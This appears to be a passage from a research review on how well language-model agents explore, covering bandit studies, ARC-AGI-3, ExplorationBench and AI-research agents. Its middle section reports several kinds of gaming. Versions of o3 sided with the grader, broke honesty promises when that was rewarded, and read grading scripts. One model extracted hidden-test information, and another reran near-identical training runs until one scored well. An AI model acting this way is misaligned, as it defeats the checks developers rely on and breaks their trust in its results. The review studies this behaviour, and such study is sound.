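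Schmied and colleagues then tested whether the largest model could work out which arm to choose. They asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score from the history and act on the result. It identified the right arm 87% of the time. When it did, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the arm with the highest score among those it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). These two arms can differ only when the right one is untried, so the model often calculated that it should try a new arm and then chose one it had tried before.

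This is the knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the right action and takes another. Ignorance of how to explore can't explain it, because the model had just written down a good method and applied it correctly. A mistaken horizon doesn't explain it well either, because the model was instructed to follow a rule that settles how much to explore. The model may have pursued the goal only weakly. But a model of this size may also fail to carry the result of a long calculation into its final answer, which would be a lack of skill, though a different one from not knowing how to explore.

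### Training on bandits

Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the payoffs they earned after reasoning in their own words. Training used 512 different bandit problems so that the models couldn't memorise the payoffs. Both models' regret fell. The smallest model's coverage, the share of arms it tried at least once, dropped at first but was 12 percentage points above its starting level after 30,000 updates. The rise in coverage matters because *When Greedy Wins* found that training can also raise bandit scores by making models exploit more.

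Training that rewarded exploration more directly, with an extra point for each untried arm the models chose, raised coverage to 70%, compared with 50% for ordinary training. Making the models try every arm once at the start improved performance most. With that help, the largest model came close to UCB even without fine-tuning. It could evidently use information well enough on these problems but had trouble gathering it.

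The trained models still explored less than they should have. The knowing-doing gap was measured in the largest model, but the smaller ones were fine-tuned, so the figures don't show how far training closed the gap. Fifty rounds are also too few to judge exploration among 20 arms, as Schmied and colleagues acknowledge.

They also trained the smallest model to play tic-tac-toe. Its average score against an opponent that moved at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss. It went from losing almost every game against a strong search program to drawing. But a tic-tac-toe player can see the whole board and has nothing to explore, so these results are evidence that training improved the model's decisions in general, but provide little evidence about exploration.

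### Rewarding discovery

Agents in larger environments have more to discover than which arm gives the highest reward. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an environment an agent discovers in three text-based games, one each about household chores, simple science experiments, and crafting objects from hidden recipes. For each game, they took a list of checkpoints from the software's internal records. A checkpoint could be a room, an object, or something the agent can do, such as opening a drawer. Their metric, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, is the fraction of these checkpoints that the agent finds.

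The first test gave agents up to 100 steps and no task except to understand the environment as fully as possible. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of the checkpoints on average across the three games. After GRPO training that rewarded only completed tasks, it found 18.8%. Training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 22.2% to 12.6%, and in the science game the model stopped after about seven steps instead of 63.

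Part of this drop may reflect how the models interpreted the request. In one household run, a model with task-only training wrote "done" after a single step, without touching anything. Training on chores may have led the model to treat a prompt without a chore as already complete. If so, it might have explored better when a chore required exploration.

Ye and colleagues then trained models on a mix of two kinds of attempts. In five out of six, the agent did an ordinary task and was rewarded for success. In the rest, it explored freely and its reward was the fraction of checkpoints it found. They tested each model with and without exploring first. When it explored first, it wrote a summary of what it had learned and then did the task with that summary in its prompt. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rate over the three games.

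| Training of Qwen3-4B | Straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Rewards for tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Rewards for exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Rewards for both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the task rewards. The training that made the model explore less also tripled its success rate, because the tests resembled the tasks it had practised. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Exploration rewards added a few more points, and only the models that had received them did consistently better when they explored first.

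In the household game, Qwen3-4B did best when trained on five task attempts for every exploration attempt. When Ye and colleagues used one task attempt for every ten exploration attempts instead, its success rate when going straight to the task fell from 90.5% to 60.9%. An agent also did worse with a summary based on only ten steps of exploration than with no summary.

Ye and colleagues also examined the models' failed runs. Repeated actions fell from 63.4% with task-only training to 24.9% with both rewards, and the rate at which agents recovered from errors rose from 0% to 20.1%. In one failed run, a model with task-only training that was trying to cool a mug gave the command to use the fridge five times in a row while standing somewhere else, each time getting a message that nothing happened. The comparison is a little uneven, because the model trained with both rewards failed fewer tasks,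 and those it still failed may have been of a different kind. Even with both rewards, actions aimed at getting information made up only 7.5% of the total in failed runs, up from 1.0%.

### How far the gains carry over

An agent could improve on these tests by remembering where things usually are, so Ye and colleagues changed the household game in three ways to make memory insufficient, with 274 tasks for each. They moved objects to new places, changed the conditions for using them (a container that usually starts open might now start closed), or added similar objects that could distract the agent. The score of the model with task-only training fell sharply. The score of the model trained with both rewards fell less, and it fell least and was highest when the model could explore first.

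The gains carried over to houses that broke the patterns of the training data, but these houses were still in the same game, with the same commands and one kind of change at a time. The results don't show whether an agent that has learned to open drawers will also look for unexpected causes of a failed chemistry experiment.

The method would also be hard to use outside games. Ye and colleagues could reward discovery because the software listed everything there was to discover, but an open research problem has no such list. They also point out that real environments are often too large to explore before starting work, so an agent has to decide what to explore as it works.

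Some models explore well without this particular training. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, found 89.5% of the checkpoints. Its notes raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on the tasks by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from the small open-weight models slightly lowered it. Claude's training, whatever it included, hadn't given it the narrow habits that task-only training gave the small models. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 also suggests that the deficit isn't permanent.

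### What training reveals about the cause

Training can change a model's skill, expectations and drive together, so better exploration after training does not by itself show that the model lacked the skill before. The bandit training may have changed all three. Every training problem lasted 50 rounds, so the models could have learned to expect 50 rounds. The extra point for untried arms rewarded novelty itself, so they could also have learned to choose new arms even when the information was useless.

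Experimenters could separate these effects by changing the problem after training. Suppose only one round remains and one arm has given high rewards. A model that has learned to weigh information would choose that arm, because it could not use anything it learned from trying another. A model that had only learned to expect 50 rounds might try a new arm anyway. If the prompt stated that the new arm always gives no reward, only a model that prefers novelty would still have a reason to choose it.

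Training with exploration rewards alone raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on tasks from 23.4% to 48.7%, though the model was never rewarded for finishing one. This points towards a gain in skill or knowledge, since greater effort is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. However, the model may have learned facts about the games during training, such as that it can carry only one object at a time. Those facts would help it finish tasks without making it a better explorer. The results in the altered houses are better evidence of skill, because some of what the model remembered about those houses was no longer true.

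The knowing-doing gap suggests why reinforcement learning might help where hints and encouragement don't. A hint gives the model information, but this model could already identify which arm to choose. Rewards change how likely it is to act on that information. If training helped, the original deficit could equally have been a weak propensity to explore or a missing skill of turning conclusions into actions.

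### What else the reward strengthens

Training reinforces exploration when exploration correlates with reward, and it can reinforce traits that developers don't want in the same way. One such trait is reward-seeking. A reward-seeker acts on its beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its work, even when users or developers want something else. It is hard to recognise because it behaves just like a well-meaning model as long as the grader rewards what people want.

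*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is seeking reward. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The grader's and users' preferences had to conflict because a model that read only about the grader's might assume that users shared them. If both copies write code in the style their grader prefers, the model is seeking reward. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it correctly identified that party.

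They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while the balance between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

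This is strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded for. It's weaker evidence about models in general, because the trend varied from test to test and the versions studied aren't the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. One person's course project can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

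The same action can also be both exploration and reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that in up to a third of runs on some tests, versions of o3 looked for the script that would grade their work and read it. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. Both behaviours count as exploration, and a coverage score that counted every file an agent opened would reward it for reading the grading script.

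### Why varied training matters

Developers need varied environments to teach agents to explore, because exploring is a waste of time in an environment that never changes. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training also favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction comes from a mathematical framework for how training pressures make traits more or less common.

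A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a habit that works in only one environment and a general strategy that works in all of them. The habit starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy, and each round of training makes whatever works in that round's environment 1% more common. If 1,000 rounds all take place in the habit's environment, both grow equally and the habit stays 1,000 times as common. If the rounds are instead spread evenly over 100 environments, each with its own equally common habit, each habit gets only ten rounds and grows by about 10%. The general strategy gets all 1,000 and becomes about 21,000 times as common as it was, which makes it about 19 times as common as any one habit.

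*Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in a toy model, where enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start. Real models are more complicated, and exploring or working out what the user wants would also be useful in many environments. Variety favours general strategies but doesn't determine which of them becomes dominant. That depends partly on how often the grader rewards something other than what people intended.

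### If the deficit disappears

Training that fixes under-exploration could make agents better at searching and make them pursue rewards more strongly. That would remove two reasons people might find under-exploration reassuring. An agent that settles on its first idea can't achieve much without help. And if it settles because it pursues goals weakly, it also seems less likely to pursue a harmful goal with much determination.

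The evidence that training improves search is much more direct than the evidence that it increases goal-directedness. None of these studies measured goal-directedness before and after exploration training, and a model that seeks reward more strongly doesn't necessarily pursue the goal in its prompt more strongly. It might work harder when it expects to be graded and less hard when it doesn't. It could then score highly on a test of goal-directedness, but the score would be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary use.

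Developers can also improve exploration without rewarding results. When Schmied and colleagues trained their smallest model to imitate 32,000 runs of UCB, it did about as well as UCB. Imitation doesn't give a model the same incentive to work out what a grader will reward. But imitation needs good examples, and for bandits a standard algorithm can produce as many as needed. Nobody has an algorithm like that for open-ended research, so developers who want agents to explore well in that setting have a stronger reason to reward results.

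## How well the strongest models of 2026 explore

Most of the training experiments used small models. The strongest models of 2026 have had far more training. Their scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that tests exploration, rose from almost zero to almost perfect within six months. Their results on other tests of exploration are much more uneven.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions on AI reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the grid changes until the player acts. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as flowers. AI models get little more instruction than that they are playing a game and should win. Nobody tells the player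 what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the only way to learn the rules is to try things. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels add rules and combine them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The number of actions people needed became the yardstick for AI agents. On each level an agent completes, it scores

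S = (h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the number a typical successful person took. A cap limits the credit for beating people. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes only a fifteenth of the score, so an agent that completes it as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores under 7%.

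This penalises exploring too little, because an agent that never tries a key can't discover what it does, and exploring too much, because trying everything everywhere wastes actions. But a low score doesn't show which mistake the agent made, or whether exploration was the problem at all, because the agent also has to work out the rules from what it sees, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Only actions count, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves.

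### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The foundation published 25 of the games and held back 110, and it tests commercial models on 55 of the hidden ones. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on these, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Scores that low mean the models rarely got past the first level, or took several times as many actions as people did. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

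GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, and the model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports another set of results, which the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
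| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize noticed that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves.

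The comparison with people makes the model look a little better than it should. The foundation paid its testers a bonus for each game they finished but nothing extra for finishing in few moves, and a wasted key press took them only about a second, so some of them probably pressed keys when they could have stopped to think. Still, the model finished nearly every level, which it couldn't have done by settling on its first idea about each game, because that idea would often have been wrong.

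### What the harnesses keep

In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries the notes it chooses to keep from one turn to the next. The other harness, a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Neither harness includes advice on how to play.

Astra's improvement over Sol came partly from the harness and partly from a better model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, fairly objects that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. But the title goes too far, because Astra still scored 62.7% in the standard harness. OpenAI had also tried retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation with Sol, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the effect.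 Tripling Sol's 7.8% would give about 23%, and tripling even its 13.3% on the easier public games would give only 40%.

For GPT-6 Astra, most of the remaining deficit lay in memory. The effect of the reasoning setting supports this.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
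| None | – | 96.7% |

More reasoning effort helped Astra a lot in the standard harness, where the model had to rebuild its understanding from its notes, but hardly at all in the adapter. If Astra had explored badly because it made too little effort, more effort should have helped in both. The score with no reasoning effort comes from Constantin. At that setting the model presumably had little reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's gain may come from keeping the record of past moves and what they did.

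An agent that forgets what it has tried will repeat itself or stop looking. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 explored hidden maps much better once a program listed the places it hadn't visited. But Akke and colleagues had found that models explored more when the prompt left out their past results. The difference may be due to the tasks. In a game, the history contains the rules, whereas in a laboratory campaign it also contains a list of candidates to imitate. Newer models may also be better at using a long history.

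Models differ in how well they take notes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 11 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness. That harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the adapter better shows what agents can do in practice, since developers have good reason to let their agents remember.

Some harnesses supply much more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness and 13% without it. The models were evidently able to follow a good method for learning the rules, but Sol didn't adopt one unprompted. By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar without instructions.

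Harnesses like this one may not work as well on new games. Before the launch, the foundation had outside researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

### Could blind search win?

One objection to ARC-AGI-3 is that crude strategies beat the games, so a high score needn't reflect intelligent exploration. Some evidence supports this. The foundation held a preview competition in 2025, won by a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture and then tried those. It scored 12.6% on three hidden games. The runner-up built a map of every screen it had seen and searched that map. Both tried as many possibilities as they could and relied on chance to find a solution.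 In one public game, pressing keys at random wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

The public games are also a poor test because they are deliberately easier than the hidden ones and anyone can study them in advance. The foundation will not list scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, and it has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves.

None of this explains the scores on the hidden games, whose rules are more varied and overlap little with those of the public games. The designers ran random players for a million steps to check that they couldn't beat any level after the tutorial. The scoring also penalizes blind search, because an agent that takes five times as many actions as a person gets 4% for the level, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at about that point. An agent that searches blindly can't use fewer actions than most people.

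A better objection is that developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions of the test. For example, when it ran Google's Gemini 3 on the second version, the model used the test's standard numbering of colours, which the prompt didn't mention. Hiding the games stops models from memorising solutions but not from practising on similar games, and outsiders can't easily check what a company trained on. If Astra had such practice, its score would be weaker evidence that it can explore a different kind of environment.

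People and models also explore these games somewhat differently. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games, and compared 144 of their successful runs with the logs of AI agents. Both groups tested hypotheses, but people more often tried things without a particular hypothesis. The agents recognised 7% to 11% of a game's rules before those rules had any effect, compared with 4% for people. Both groups later corrected about three-quarters of their wrong conclusions.

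Guessing the rules early saves actions when a game works as expected, but it is riskier when the world contradicts what the agent already knows.

### Worlds that contradict the manual

In *ExplorationBench* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues built two such worlds, AlienCode and AlienLogic. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules to discover. Every whole number in a program silently turns into another one, so an instruction to print 100 prints 127. A command called SHATTER multiplies. Another command picks an item from a list, counting from one although the manual states that it counts from zero. AlienLogic is a system for writing formal proofs in which 24 rules of inference differ from the usual ones.

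The model starts with a flawed manual and a few worked examples. In each of four rounds, it can make up to 12 calls to run experiments it chooses, and it sees exactly what each program prints or whether each proof passes. After every round, the researchers copy the conversation, switch off the tools, and ask the model to solve 70 new tasks, three times each. A program checks the answers.

The researchers tested ten systems, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, each at its highest reasoning setting. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Each system had three separate runs in each world. The table gives some of the final scores in AlienCode, where no run had scored above 15.7% before exploring. The last column shows how the systems did when the researchers gave them the correct rules.

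| System | Best run | Average run | Worst run | Given the rules, no exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 39.0% |

In one of the best runs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a single program whose output revealed two shifted counting rules. These rules matter in 51 of the 70 tasks, and Sol's score rose from 11.0% to 81.9% in that round. The rules contradict the patterns in human text, so Sol couldn't have gotten the answers from those patterns. This is good evidence against the view that language models only rearrange what people have written.

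### Choosing experiments and using the results

The researchers also varied whether models ran experiments and who chose them. In one condition, models had the same number of turns to think but ran no experiments, and no system scored above 11.0% in AlienCode. In another, every system received the results of the same fixed set of automatically generated experiments, and the median score was 5.7%. In a third, a fresh copy of each model received the experiments from that model's best run, one at a time, and only had to interpret them. The median score was 41.2%, compared with 67.4% for the best runs in which models chose their own experiments.

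*ExplorationBench* concludes that exploration works best when a system designs its own experiments. The large gap between the fixed experiments and the replayed ones shows that the choice of experiments matters. The gap between the replays and the models' own runs is less convincing, because it compares one replay with the best of three runs. Using each system's average run instead, the median across the ten systems is 43.0%, barely above the replays. But the replays used the experiments from the best run, so a system may still benefit from designing its own experiments, though probably by much less than 26 points.

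In AlienLogic, replays did as well as the models' own runs. Finding the rules was the hard part, since systems given the rules scored 96% to 100%, while the best run without them scored 81.0%. In AlienCode, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better after discovering most of the rules than after reading all of them, presumably because exploring gave it practice. Even when a model correctly stated every rule a task required, it solved the task only 73.4% of the time. This resembles the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in a small model on bandit problems, though the AlienCode tasks were harder and the models succeeded far more often.

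### The same model on a bad day

Kimi K3 finished one AlienCode run at 79.0% and another at 5.7%. When a model answered the same questions again with the same knowledge, its score hardly changed, so the difference between the runs arose during exploration. Numbers inside a function change differently from numbers elsewhere, and 69 of the 70 tasks depend on this rule. In the 5.7% run, Kimi stated the rule correctly before its first experiment, then dropped it and never stated it again. It went on finding other rules, 22 in all by the end, while its score fell from 15.2% after the second round to 5.7% after the fourth.

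Six of the 30 AlienCode runs ended at least three points below an earlier score. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a similar reversal in AlienLogic. After the first round, it correctly concluded that one theorem could not be proved. It then adopted a workaround that works only in simpler cases, and got the theorem wrong from then on.

Every AlienCode run used at least 45 of its 48 calls, so lack of effort doesn't explain these failures. Lost memory doesn't explain them either, because the harness kept the full conversation along with the models' reasoning. Bad luck in choosing experiments can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers replayed the same experiments to one system, Hy4 preview, three times, it scored 47.1%, 10.0% and 46.7%, so the differences must have come from the conclusions it drew.

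Three runs per system are too few to measure precisely how unreliable each one is. GPT-5.6 Sol's runs were within 15 points of each other and Qwen's within 5, so large swings aren't inevitable. But Claude Opus 5 had the best run of all and another that ended 40 points lower. Systems' ranks in the two worlds were also only weakly correlated (0.35).

### Choosing between two colleagues

Agents increasingly pass work to other agents, so they have to find out which ones do it well. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this as a bandit problem. An agent assigned each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. Before each choice, it saw how often it had used each peer and how well each had done. The agents were Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, all old models by late 2026.

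Over 30 runs, all three tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it almost to the end. UCB usually came to favour the better peer while still trying the other occasionally.

A gap of ten percentage points is hard to detect in 50 rounds, though. By a rough calculation, an agent that gave each peer 25 questions would see the worse one tie or beat the better one 28% of the time. An agent that always asked the worse peer would get only about five fewer correct answers than one that always asked the better peer. Settling after a few rounds is still too early, but even a sensible agent would pick the wrong peer fairly often.

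A second experiment gives clearer evidence of harm. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each received a different passage of text, only two of which helped answer the question. The useful passages moved to different agents with each question, so agents had no reason to keep favouring the same peer. They often did so anyway, and did worse than agents that chose peers at random, although their prompts told them to balance exploration and exploitation. An algorithm related to UCB did much better with the same information.

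Choi and colleagues call insufficient exploration a fundamental limitation of current agents. Their experiment with two peers shows that the lock-in seen in 2024 persisted in GPT-5, even though the prompt listed each peer's record. But it can't establish that insufficient exploration is a fundamental limitation of the models of late 2026.

### Rules that change without notice

In ARC-AGI-3 and *ExplorationBench*, the rules an agent has discovered stay true. Many real environments change, so an agent has to notice when its knowledge is out of date. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated decisions in finance, health care, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

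An agent sees a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and picks one of four responses from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which response is best. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see how well all four responses would do. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One number stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to work in the opposite direction. Random choices score 0% and perfect choices score 100%. Only the real cases count towards the score.

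| Model | Score | Different test cases tried | Changes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6% |

The study also included two other small models, and its strongest OpenAI model was GPT-6 Sol. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra, which belongs to the same generation as Sol.

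The models that tried few test cases did badly, which suggests that they explored too little. But when Wang and colleagues required a minimum number of tests before every batch, the average number rose from 34 to 54 and the average score fell by two points. When they instead kept the completed cases in the prompt, which the main version removed, the average score rose by 9.4 points. They infer that the models can learn from good evidence but choose uninformative tests. That is plausible, though they didn't measure how informative the tests were. Weak pursuit of the goal could produce the same result, because an agent required to run extra tests might choose them carelessly. Part of the difficulty is again memory, since a real agent would normally remember the cases it had already handled.

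After the rule changed, the six better models lost 27 points on average, and none fully recovered by the end. In over a third of the episodes, the models described the rule the same way after the change as before it. They were more likely to notice that a new number had started to matter than that an old one had reversed its effect. An agent that still looks at the right numbers but reads one of them backwards has less reason to suspect an error. Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 points but hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's, so the changing rule was not that model's main obstacle.

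### Which deficits remain

In games with fixed rules and clear feedback, the strongest models mostly no longer show the early lock-in that Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in GPT-4, or wander through places they have already visited, provided the harness keeps a record of those places. GPT-6 Astra was also consistent in ARC-AGI-3, scoring at least 96.7% in the adapter at every reasoning setting in the table. That would be impossible if one run in five had collapsed the way Kimi's did.

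The models that took the harder tests still have three weaknesses. They choose experiments that reveal little, they abandon correct conclusions or cling to outdated ones, and the same model can do very well in one run and very badly in the next. Noisy measurements also still cause trouble, as in Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory, where GPT-6.1 Sol did badly.

It isn't clear whether these weaknesses come from the tasks or the models. The three models with the best results, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were not tested in *ExplorationBench* or *AdaExploreBench*. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both ARC-AGI-3 and *ExplorationBench*. It scored 7.8% on the games in the standard harness, but averaged 79.5% in AlienCode, where it kept its reasoning. A model that improved on Sol as much as Astra did in the games might succeed in AlienCode every time, or it might still fail occasionally,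 because the misleading manual tests whether a model will give up a belief and the games don't. Running Astra several times in AlienCode would do much to settle this.

Reliability is the most important of these open questions for agents that work without supervision. A user who can check the results can run a model three times and keep the best run, which is how *ExplorationBench* calculates its headline scores. An agent working alone on a problem with no answer key cannot check its results this way, and Kimi's bad run would have looked like steady progress because its list of correctly stated rules kept growing.

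## What weak exploration means for AI systems that improve AI

Autonomous capability growth, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little human direction, would require agents to research questions that nobody has answered yet. How much weak exploration would slow this growth depends on which parts of research need exploration and whether developers can compensate with extra runs or occasional human help.

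### Where research needs exploration

AI research involves choosing a question, proposing methods, running experiments and judging the results. When choosing a question, a researcher may spend a few days on each of several directions to see which looks promising. An agent that commits to one direction on the first day doesn't learn how promising the others are.

An AI system that proposes methods needs to propose a wide range of them, because testing can't find a method that was never proposed. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that didn't reason before answering produced very similar ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. No model suggested unprompted that an effect might not exist, which people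 do more readily.

Running experiments resembles a bandit problem because a team has to divide a limited number of GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip) among methods whose value it doesn't know. Small tests use little compute but can mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. An agent that drops such a design after a small test makes the same mistake as a greedy policy that abandons the better slot machine after one failure.

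Judging results includes deciding whether they settle the question or whether another experiment would be worth the time and money. An agent that overrates its evidence will stop experimenting too early, even if it did the earlier steps well.

Agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). In some projects, they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so they do much of the exploration that agents do badly.

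### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents do without that help. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving a different kind of data from before. Each agent had six days, GPU time, web access and $3,000 to spend on model use. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions, giving the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

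The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Their first hypotheses also resembled the original researchers' early ideas, so they started in roughly the right place.

In trial runs, agents had stopped exploring too soon. Kirgis and colleagues therefore told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged that they had explored enough, but this didn't solve the problem. The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours comparing three methods. The first method gave some positive results, and after five hours the agent settled on it and disregarded the others. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

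Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They rarely handed the problem to a new copy with no memory of the failed attempts, although this had helped models in JafariRaviz and colleagues' search tasks. The AI reviewer they used to check their drafts never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

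Kirgis and colleagues then gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and it failed in a different way. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly moving from one hypothesis to the next, and began to scale up a candidate only when most of the money was gone. Its experiments were again too small to be conclusive, and it produced nothing new.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. The agents also had no option to report that they had failed, which may have contributed to the detector agent's sweeping negative claim. But the agents' unused budgets don't depend on anyone's opinion of the papers, and other researchers have also found that agents leave budget unused. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), agents had to work out what a hidden judge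 rewarded by submitting attempts and studying the scores. They improved when they had more scores to learn from, but by default they didn't use their full budget.

### Rediscovering a training method

The research group Epoch AI set a narrower task with a numerical score, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

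On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training slower, and some of its score came from repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to do well. Owen and Bye corrected for both and estimated 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so this result may understate what Anthropic's own researchers can get from such a model.

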